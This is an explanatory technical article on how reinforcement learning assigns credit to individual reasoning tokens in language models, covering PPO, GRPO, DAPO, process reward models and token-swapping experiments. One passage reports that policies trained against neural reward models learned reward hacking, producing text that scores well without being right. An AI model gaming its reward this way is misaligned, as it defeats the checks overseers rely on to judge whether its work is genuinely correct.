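# Token significance in reinforcement learning for language models: which reasoning tokens matter and how they are credited

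## How training by reward assigns credit to reasoning tokens

Token significance is a score or label for how much a token matters in a language model's reasoning, under some stated definition of "matters". Interest in it comes from how language models learn to reason. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the training algorithm makes everything in that attempt slightly more or less likely to recur. The attempt may run to thousands of words, but the check yields one number. The credit assignment problem is to work out how far each piece of the text was responsible for that number. This problem is much older than language models. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) cite a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky for it in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

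### Writing as a sequence of choices

A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The prompt and all the tokens written so far make up the prefix. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training. In a reasoning model, most of the rollout is a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), the working that the model writes before its answer.

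*From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes text generation as a decision process. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the reward $R$ arrives only at the end. Each new state is the old prefix plus the chosen token. Unlike a robot's step, which may slip, a given token always leads to the same new state, so the only remaining randomness comes from the model's sampling of later tokens.

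When a program can check the final answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used it to train the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A mathematics rollout earned 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, code was scored by running test cases, and a further reward covered formatting. None of these rewards measured the quality of the reasoning steps. Wang, Yu and colleagues observe in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) that RLVR systems generally train on all tokens, with little understanding of which ones help the reasoning.

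### The policy gradient, value and advantage

Nearly all of these systems rest on one formula, the policy gradient. It gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected reward goes up:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, $a_t$, after the prefix $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that would make that token more likely. $\Psi_t$ scales this change, and a negative $\Psi_t$ makes the token less likely. Credit assignment here means choosing $\Psi_t$.

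The crudest choice is to set $\Psi_t$ to the total reward for every token. A more refined one needs two definitions. The value $V(s)$ of a prefix is the reward the model can expect if it carries on writing from there. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward if it first writes token $a$ and then carries on. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, the value of a prefix is the chance that the model goes on to reach the right answer. Because adding a token leads to exactly one new prefix, a token's advantage is the change in that chance when the token is added. If 40% of continuations from a prefix end in the right answer, but only 10% do once the model has written "minus", the advantage of "minus" is −0.3. These changes add up along the trace, so on a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, the advantages of all the tokens in a correct rollout sum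 to 0.6, regardless of its length.

Schulman and colleagues list six choices for $\Psi_t$ in the formula, including the total reward and the advantage. With the advantage, the estimate of $g$ has almost the lowest possible variance across batches of rollouts. The true advantage is unknown, so training algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### PPO: a critic and a clip

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of each state. The usual way of turning those predictions into advantages is the estimator from the 2015 paper:

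$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (taken as 1 here for simplicity). The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the credit relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's credit is the change in the critic's prediction across that token, which has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the final reward minus the critic's prediction for the prefix, which is noisier but not biased by the critic's errors.

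PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

with $\varepsilon$ typically 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become 20% more likely, the algorithm gains nothing by raising it further. The limit matters because PPO reuses each batch for several updates. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

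In principle PPO already gives every token its own credit, but the critic is its weak part when the policy is a language model. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds heavily to the memory and compute needed, and it has to learn the value of thousands of prefixes from a reward that comes only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long traces make this harder, since the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. The paper compares PPO with the critic-free method described below on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with $\lambda$ at the common default of 0.95, but nearly as well with $\lambda$ at 1.0. That is one model on one task, but it fits the suspicion that the critic's token-by-token predictions were doing harm, since $\lambda = 1$ relies on them least.

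### GRPO: one number per rollout

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It drops the critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_{i} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

In a group of four rollouts, one correct with reward 1 and three wrong with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token gets the value of its rollout. In the correct rollout, +1.73 applies to the greeting, the arithmetic and any false start that the model later abandoned. In a wrong rollout, −0.58 applies even to 3,000 flawless tokens if the only mistake is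 a dropped sign near the end.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one rollout in sixteen is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. Some descriptions of GRPO, including Zhang's, omit the division, so the four rollouts above would get +0.75 and −0.25. If all the rollouts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

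GRPO then puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective. Write $C_{i,t}$ for PPO's clipped term at token $t$ of rollout $i$, with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage, and $L_i$ for the number of tokens in that rollout. The algorithm maximises the average of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t} C_{i,t} \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The last term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, but the factor $1/L_i$ makes the amount depend on the rollout's length. Each rollout has the same total weight, so a token in an 8,000-token wrong answer is pushed down a quarter as much as a token in a 2,000-token wrong answer.

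### DAPO's changes to GRPO

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained the openly available model Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, and it scored only 30% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek had trained the same model to 47%. *DAPO* (2025) describes the algorithm that closed this gap, which keeps GRPO's single advantage per rollout but changes most of the rest of the method.

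Averaging now runs over all the tokens in the group at once, with $1/\sum_i L_i$ replacing the two separate averages, so a token's weight in the update no longer depends on the length of its own rollout. The team also raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, keeping the lower one at 0.2, because they reasoned that the old limit held back unlikely tokens. A token at probability 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 was effectively unrestricted because its ceiling was 1.08. (DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement stage for R1, because a low limit cut off the update for many tokens.) Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and draws more until the batch is full. The team removed the drift penalty, reasoning that a model learning to write long traces has to move far from where it began. They first left rollouts that hit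 the length limit out of the update, then added a penalty that grows from zero at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

| Configuration | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out cut-off rollouts | 36 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

The team added the changes one after another, so the gain listed for each depends partly on the order. The largest gain came from dynamic sampling, which is unrelated to how credit is divided among tokens. Averaging over all tokens added only one point, but the team kept it because it made training steadier and response length grow less wildly. Together, the changes raised accuracy by 20 points while leaving credit uniform within each rollout. That is a useful comparison for later proposals for token-level credit, many of which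 start from GRPO or DAPO.

### Why uniform credit works at all

Training works even though it gives "Let me think" the same credit as the decisive line of algebra, because most of the undeserved changes to token probabilities cancel out.

When the choice between two words makes no difference to the answer, the changes that training makes to their scores cancel on average. Suppose the model writes "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4, and computes those probabilities from a raw score for each word. Rewarding "so" raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and rewarding "thus" lowers the score of "so" in proportion to 0.6. Ten correct rollouts contain "so" about six times and "thus" about four, so the net change to the score of "so" is proportional to 6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. Wrong rollouts contain the two words in the same proportions, so the changes from punishing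 them cancel as well.

At another position, the model might write a plus or a minus sign with equal probability, where plus leads to the right answer 80% of the time and minus 20%. Correct rollouts then contain plus four times as often as minus, and wrong rollouts the reverse. The updates don't cancel out, so the model shifts towards plus even though no one labelled this position as important.

Averaged over the tokens the model samples, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is zero, because the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to 1. Schulman and colleagues use this in an appendix to the 2015 paper to prove that any part of $\Psi_t$ that depends only on what came before the token drops out of the expected update, leaving the part that depends on the token, which is its advantage. Weighting every token's update by the final reward therefore moves the model, on average, in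 the same direction as weighting each update by the token's true advantage.

GRPO satisfies the conditions of that proof only roughly. Its factor $1/L_i$ depends on the rollout's final length, which earlier tokens can influence. If a token makes wrong answers longer but not more frequent, it reduces the penalty on each token in those answers, so the updates to its probability do not quite cancel. Consistent with this, *DAPO* reports that under GRPO's averaging, overlong responses full of gibberish and repeated words were not penalized enough, and response length grew.

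### The cost is noise

The updates to an irrelevant token cancel only on average, and each training run uses a finite sample of rollouts. In a single batch, "so" may happen to appear in more than its share of the correct rollouts, and the update then makes the model more likely to write "so" even though the word did not affect the reward. Each irrelevant token adds a little of this noise. According to Zhang, when all actions share one baseline, the variance of the whole update grows in proportion to the number of actions times the variance of the reward.

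Traces have become long enough for this to matter. By Zhang's figures, a rollout takes about 500 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 10,000 to more than 30,000 on hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on AIME 2025. If the outcome depends on the same few decisions at both lengths, going from 500 tokens to 23,000 multiplies the variance by 46, and the algorithm needs roughly 46 times as many rollouts to estimate the credit for those decisions with the same precision. This calculation assumes that the noise from different tokens is independent, which is only approximately true.

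Zhang nevertheless judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for traces of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, partly because the critical decisions are few compared with the total. That is an odd reason, since a smaller share of decisive tokens means a larger share of noise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results are better evidence that uniform credit works. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% under GRPO. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout for most of the run and 65,536 afterwards. Training on that many rollouts can evidently average out a great deal of noise. Finer credit could achieve the same learning with fewer rollouts, and perhaps better final performance where noise would otherwise completely hide a weak signal.

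Uniform credit gives every token in a response the same multiplier, $\Psi_t$, but the size of the update still varies, because the multiplier is applied to $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is tiny where the model was already nearly certain. In terms of the raw scores from the earlier example, rewarding a token that had probability 0.99 raises its own score in proportion to 0.01, compared with 0.7 for a token that had probability 0.3. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the usual criticism that GRPO and DAPO update a stock opening such as "Let me think" just as strongly as the sum on which the answer depends, "23+45=68". This overstates the effect of stock phrases that the model always completes the same way, which change the model very little. Uniform credit wastes updates mainly at positions where the model could easily have written something else and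 the choice made no difference, as with "so" and "thus".

### Scoring each step instead

A process reward model is a separate model that scores each step of a reasoning trace, such as a line of a derivation. Its training labels come from people, a stronger model, or sampling. With sampling, a step counts as good if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. Zhang argues that such models are best understood as a form of credit assignment, because they split one final reward among the steps.

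*DeepSeekMath* describes a version for GRPO. The process reward model scores every step of every rollout in the group, the algorithm normalises the scores, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of 0.9, −1.2 and 0.3, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0, tokens in the second get −0.9, and tokens in the third get +0.3. The first step's high score is cancelled by the scores that follow, so step scores do not by themselves isolate what each step contributed.

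DeepSeek later stopped using neural reward models, including process-based ones, for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking as the reason: over a long training run, the policy finds text that scores well without being right. Retraining the reward model to counter this takes computing power and complicates the system. For general tasks, DeepSeek used a preference-based reward model in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps of a later training stage, because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises two further reasons from DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The DAPO team also cited reward hacking when it chose to reward only the checked final answer.

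*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a program can check answers in mathematics and code, which removes much of the need for a process reward model, and that scoring each step would have kept the model from learning to correct itself. The first claim is sound, but the second is a guess, because the model was not trained with step scores. The worry is still reasonable, since a grader that penalizes every false step also penalizes the attempts from which a model could learn to recover.

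Even if a process reward model could not be fooled, it would judge only whether a step is correct, as Khandoga and colleagues point out, and a correct step may contribute nothing to the answer. For example, a trace may correctly verify that 7 is prime when the problem has nothing to do with primes.

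## What it can mean for a token to be significant

Papers on token significance use "significant" in at least four senses. A token can matter because it carries information about the answer, because choosing it changed the chance of success, because the model was unsure what to write at that point, or because training on it changes the model a lot. Papers often switch between these senses, even though a token can be significant in one sense but not another.

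### An invented trace

Suppose a small model has to work out 23 + 45 and writes: "Let me think. 23 + 45 = 68. So the answer is 68. Wait, check: 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 4 = 6. 68." The figures for this model are made up for illustration.

The model solves such problems 80% of the time. It opens with "Let" with probability 0.98. At the sum, it writes "68" with probability 0.9 and otherwise mistakenly writes "58". It then writes "So" with probability 0.6 or "Thus" with probability 0.4. After stating an answer, it writes "Wait" with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops. Checking is risky for this model because after "Wait" it keeps a right answer only 60% of the time and corrects a wrong one about 27% of the time.

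### Information about the answer

The mutual information between a token $Y$ and the correct answer $Z$ is the amount by which seeing the token reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer:

$$I(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z} p(y,z)\,\log\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}$$

*Not All Tokens Matter* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on shortening reasoning, treats this as the ideal measure of significance. It makes sense only over a collection of problems, because a single problem has a fixed correct answer and so no uncertainty to reduce. If the collection has 100 equally likely answers, the reader starts with ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of uncertainty (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The model's sum is right nine times in ten and ten too low otherwise, so seeing it leaves about 0.3 nats of uncertainty, and the token carries about 4.3 nats of information. "Let", "So" and "Wait"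 appear equally often whatever the answer is, so they carry no information about it.

Scoring tokens one at a time fails when tokens repeat information or are informative only together. The second "68" scores as high as the first, although it tells a reader who has seen the first nothing new. If only the last two digits of a sum count, one random operand carries no information about the result, but the two operands together determine it. The second case undermines a proof in which Liu and colleagues argue that dropping insignificant tokens reduces accuracy only slightly. They assume that each such token carries almost no information by itself, then apply the same limit to its information given the tokens before it. That step fails for the second operand, which determines the result once the first is known.

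The joint distribution of tokens and answers is too large to compute, so Liu and colleagues used the score from a text-compression model and assumed that it rises with the information a token carries about the answer. To check the scores, they labelled 100 samples by hand, marking numbers, formulas and derivation steps as significant and most linking words and fillers as insignificant.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, label tokens in almost the opposite way. They estimated how strongly the model's internal state at each position depends on the correct answer. The estimate was unusually high at no more than 5% of positions, where the most common tokens included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The two results are compatible because a word is different from the internal state that produces it. That state summarises everything before it,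 so the model can write an empty word like "So" just when it has worked out the answer.

### Change in the chance of success

In the second sense, a token's significance is its advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is the change it makes to the chance of success. Writing "68" raises the model's chance from 0.80 to 0.88, a credit of +0.08. "So" changes nothing, because "Thus" would have worked equally well. "Wait" lowers the chance from 0.88 to 0.60, a credit of −0.28, because the answer was already right and the model might now change it. If the model had mistakenly written "58", "Wait" would have raised the chance from 0.08 to 0.27. Credit in this sense depends on the token's context, so a list of important words cannot capture it.

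A position can also have a lot at stake even if the token written there earned little. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, call this the forking value, the variance of the chance of success over the tokens that the model might write next:

$$\nu(s) = \text{Var}_{x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\, Q(s,x)$$

The forking value is 0.058 at the sum and 0.034 at "Wait", although the "Wait" token itself received more credit. A slip at the sum would have lowered the chance of success by 0.72, but the model wrote the likely token and so gained little. Zhao and colleagues prove that the forking values along a response add up, on average, to the variance of the reward. For a problem with an 80% success rate, that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the average total across positions is fixed for each problem.

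### The model's uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and surprisal measures how unlikely the token it actually wrote was:

$$H(s) = -\sum_x \pi(x \mid s)\log \pi(x \mid s), \qquad \text{surprisal} = -\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is the average surprisal at a position, so every token at that position shares one entropy but has its own surprisal. In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. One group improved results by training only on high-entropy positions, and another did so by reducing the influence of low-probability tokens, which are common at those positions. Lv, Zheng and colleagues score each token as 1 minus the ratio of its surprisal to the position's entropy. The score averages zero at every position and is negative when a token's surprisal exceeds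 the entropy. In the trace, "Wait" scores −0.97, and stopping there would have scored +0.42. The method trains on tokens in a middle band of this score, dropping those that are predictable or extremely surprising for their position.

Entropy can also be high where the model is fairly certain of the next token. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises this objection, pointing to positions with one clear favourite and a long, flat tail of unlikely tokens. If the favourite has probability 0.9 and 10,000 other tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens.

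The entropy at a position limits its forking value. Zhao and colleagues split the forking value into two factors, $\nu = C\kappa$. Here $C = 1 - \sum_x \pi(x \mid s)^2$ is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, and $\kappa$ is half the average squared difference in success between two differing draws. Since $C$ is never larger than the entropy and $\kappa$ is at most one half, a position with almost no entropy has almost no forking value. High entropy does not guarantee a high forking value, however. "So" sits at the most uncertain position in the trace, and its forking value is zero. The limit also applies only to an average over what the model might write, so a slip with probability 0.001 can still ruin an answer at a position whose entropy is only 0.008 nats.

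### Leverage on learning

The fourth sense concerns the training update. A token's leverage is the size of the gradient that it contributes:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell_t\| = |\omega_t| \cdot \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\|$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the token's term in the training objective. The coefficient $\omega_t$ is roughly the advantage that the algorithm assigns, and it drops to zero when clipping removes the token (a penalty for drifting from a reference model adds another term). *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that the other factor shrinks along with entropy as the model becomes certain. Within one response, where all tokens share the same advantage, tokens with higher entropy therefore tend to have more leverage.

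In GRPO, the size of the advantage can differ across responses. If four of the five responses in a group are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. A token in the wrong response then has four times as much influence on the update as an equally uncertain token in a correct one.

A simple stand-in for leverage is the push on the token's own raw score, which is the advantage times one minus the token's probability. The table compares the four senses using illustrative values, and calculates leverage this way with an advantage of +0.5.

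| Token | Information about the answer (nats) | Change in chance of success | Entropy at the position (nats) | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| "68" (first) | 4.3 | +0.08 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| "So" | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| "Wait" | 0 | −0.28 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

"68" ranks highest on information, and "So" ranks highest on uncertainty. "Wait" ranks highest on both effect and leverage, but training on a rollout where it lowered the chance of success makes it more likely. Other rollouts correct this mistake on average. Leverage can't be used to detect it, because it measures only how far the model moves, not whether it moves in the right direction.

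Which column to use depends on the purpose. Information is a reasonable guide for shortening a finished text. For deciding what to reinforce, the policy gradient requires the change in the chance of success, and the other three are substitutes that take less computation.

### Credit needs an alternative and a way of continuing

The measured change in the chance of success from a token depends on two choices. One is what to compare the token with. $Q - V$ compares "68" with the model's average behaviour at that position, which includes writing "68", and gives +0.08. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compares the token with the model's best alternative, which here gives 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.80. For a token of probability $p$, $Q - V$ is $(1-p)$ times the gap between that token and the average alternative. A token that the model was nearly certain to write therefore has a small $Q -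 V$, however bad the alternatives were.

The other choice is which model continues from the step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) scores a step by how it changes the success rate of a separate model, the prover, that continues from there. A very strong prover reaches the answer from either a right step or a wrong one, so both score zero, but a prover that succeeds only from the right step gives them different scores.

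A correct step can also receive little credit if the model is unlikely to get the remaining steps right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a task in which the final answer is certain to be correct if every choice is right, and has a 50% chance of being correct otherwise. If a model picks at random between two options for each of ten choices, getting one choice right raises its chance of success from 50% to 50.1%.

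Zhang builds both choices into the definition of credit:

$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \,\big|\, \text{same state},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\big]$$

The rule $q$ picks the alternative token $a'$. The protocol $\rho$ fixes everything afterwards, including the model that writes the continuation, the length limit, the checker and the source of randomness. Two studies that use different $q$ or $\rho$ measure different quantities, so their numbers can differ even if both are correct.

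Zhang proves that an experimenter can estimate this credit without bias by restoring the same state before each token and running both branches under the same protocol. Without that experiment, records of texts, tokens and rewards may not settle even whether the credit is positive. Suppose a hidden coin makes a system write token A on heads and token B on tails. The text before the token never varies, and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds fit these records:

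| Coin | Token written | Reward observed | Reward for the other token, world 1 | Reward for the other token, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, A would always give a reward of 1 and B would give it half the time, so the credit of A over B is +½. In world 2 the reverse is true, so the credit is −½. Both worlds produce identical records, so no statistical method can distinguish them, however much data it has. We could distinguish them by going back to a moment when the system wrote A and making it write B, which would give a reward of 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2.

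Zhang observes that, with a fixed model and fixed settings, the visible prefix of a plain reasoning trace is close to the full state, so little that affects the outcome is hidden. An agent that browses the web depends on much that isn't in its text. Even for a plain trace, feeding the text back in doesn't restore the state exactly, because the model's recomputed cache differs slightly from the original. Matteson found that even when two identical batches of branches were both run from the cached state, they disagreed on the sign of 9–23% of the usable credit estimates.

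The more common mistake is to infer a token's effect without running the experiment. If a model writes "Wait" mostly when its reasoning is going wrong, the word will appear more often in wrong traces even if it helps. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) cautions that studies can show only correlation if they just rank positions or compare scores with final answers. Zhang treats scores from critics and judge models as proxies until someone checks them against real continuations, and entropy should be treated the same way.

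### Tokens, blocks and steps

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, does so without regard to where the model makes decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of "2024", which may take one to four tokens, with the model mostly deciding at the first. If a tokenizer cut "68" into "6" and "8", the whole +0.08 would go to "6", because the incorrect "58" already differs at the first digit. The pair's total credit would stay the same, because the credit of any step or block is the value at its end minus the value at its start, however the tokenizer divides it.

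Whole reasoning steps are also easier to measure than single tokens. In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) score steps partly because the effects of single tokens are often too small to estimate efficiently. They ran 128 continuations from each prefix, for 30,000 steps. The average step in a successful trace raised the chance of success by 0.032, and the average step in a failed one lowered it by 0.021. When the chance of success is near one half, the standard error of one such difference is about 0.06, which is larger than either average effect, so even individual steps are hard to score with that many continuations. Measuring a token's effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 20,000 continuations from each of two prefixes.

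Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, bring blocks into the update itself, arguing that one decision, such as defining a variable, often spans several tokens. In place of the single-token probability ratio $\rho_t$ that PPO clips, they use a weighted combination over a block of $K$ tokens:

$$\tilde{\rho}_t = \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{K} \beta_n \log \rho_{t+n-1}\Big), \qquad \sum_n \beta_n = 1$$

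Multiplying the ratios together is unstable. If five tokens each become 10% more likely, the product of their ratios is 1.61, far above PPO's usual limit of 1.2, while their weighted combination is 1.10. *AcceRL* (2026), which studies models that control robots, uses single-token ratios because one outlier could otherwise cause the learning signal of a whole block to be clipped away.

With blocks of up to five tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.1% on the coding benchmark HumanEval, compared with 80.5% when trained with PPO, a gain of six problems out of 164. In tests on a smaller model, the method worked best when later tokens supplied only 10–20% of the signal. These results give limited support for using blocks as the unit of credit, because the method doesn't change each token's advantage and keeps most of the weight on the next token.

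The argument for single tokens over blocks is that a block's credit usually comes from a few places inside it. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning substantially changes a model's next-token probabilities at only a small fraction of positions. It tests the importance of these positions by swapping single tokens between the original and trained models.

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures credit over blocks, then applies it only to the tokens in each block that had low probability. If the cutoff for low probability were above 0.9, the credit for "23 + 45 = 68" in the trace would go to "68", and the copied operands would get none. Restricting credit to low-probability tokens raised a 1.1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 55.0% to 56.7%. Blocks containing two low-probability tokens did slightly better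 than blocks containing five, and blocks containing 100 did much worse, so measuring at every token would probably have added little. The same restriction raised accuracy with plain GRPO, which doesn't measure block credit, from 45.7% to 53.6%, so much of the benefit of singling out tokens may come from leaving the near-certain ones out of the update.

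## Measuring a token's effect by changing it

The most direct way to find out what a token does is to change it and see what happens to the answer. Of all the labelling methods, this one comes closest to measuring how much a token changes the chance of success. It also takes the most compute, because the model has to run again for every change.

### Swapping tokens between a model and its trained version

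In *Sparse but Critical*, a team at Alibaba used interventions to find which tokens account for the gains from reinforcement learning. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning, one using DAPO and the other (SimpleRL) using GRPO.

The team first located the differences. A trained model wrote solutions to AIME problems, and at every position the team compared the next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the two models gave after the same prefix. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

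$$D_{\text{JS}}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The divergence is 0 where the two models give every token the same probability and log 2, or 0.69, where no token is possible under both. It is 0.02 if one model splits its probability 60/40 between two words and the other splits it 40/60, and 0.37 if the splits are 90/10 and 10/90. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

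The team then tested whether the remaining positions mattered. In forward cross-sampling, the base model writes the solution, but the trained model chooses the token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. After a set number of these interventions, the base model finishes alone. Reverse cross-sampling swaps the roles. The table counts only interventions that changed the token, because both models would often have written the same one.

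| Trained version and test | Base model's tokens replaced | Base model's accuracy (%) | Trained model's tokens replaced | Trained model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 → over 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 → under 4 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
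| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5 → over 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32 → under 4.5 |

On AIME 2024, changing an average of 38 tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy to SimpleRL's, and 29 changes in the other direction removed the gain. Accuracy moved gradually as more tokens were swapped, so the gain did not depend on one decisive token. The team chose a different threshold for most of these experiments, between 0.03 and 0.1, so the counts in different rows are only roughly comparable.

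Many of the swapped tokens look interchangeable to a reader. The base model's replacements were mostly sensible in context, yet they disrupted the trained model's reasoning. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, although the models agreed in most places where it appeared. In the invented trace, "So" and "Thus" led to equal success rates, but in a real model two words with the same meaning can lead to different continuations.

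As expected, the swaps transfer the skill, because a mixture that follows the trained model wherever the two models clearly disagree is nearly the trained model itself. The informative result is that they clearly disagree at so few tokens. The experiment measures only the joint effect of the swaps, so some of the 38 may have done nothing. It also needs the trained model, so it can't label tokens for the training run that produces that model.

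### Sampling continuations from a prefix

Labelling tokens during training requires a method that works with the current model alone. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, kept PPO's update but replaced its critic with sampling. To value a prefix $s$, they feed the text back into the model, sample $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ and average the rewards:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

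The credit for whatever the model wrote between two prefixes is the difference between their values:

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

The general formula adds any reward received at that step, which is zero until the answer. To save computation, VinePPO calculates one credit per reasoning step and gives it to every token in the step. It samples nine continuations per prefix by default and uses them only to estimate values, not as training data.

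The estimate is right on average for any $K$, even 1. Its errors also partly offset each other. If the estimated value at the boundary between two steps is too high by chance, the earlier step gets too much credit and the later step gets too little, by the same amount.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on grade-school and competition mathematics, and VinePPO beat both PPO and GRPO. With the smaller model, accuracy improved each time they increased the number of continuations, from 1 to 3 to 9.

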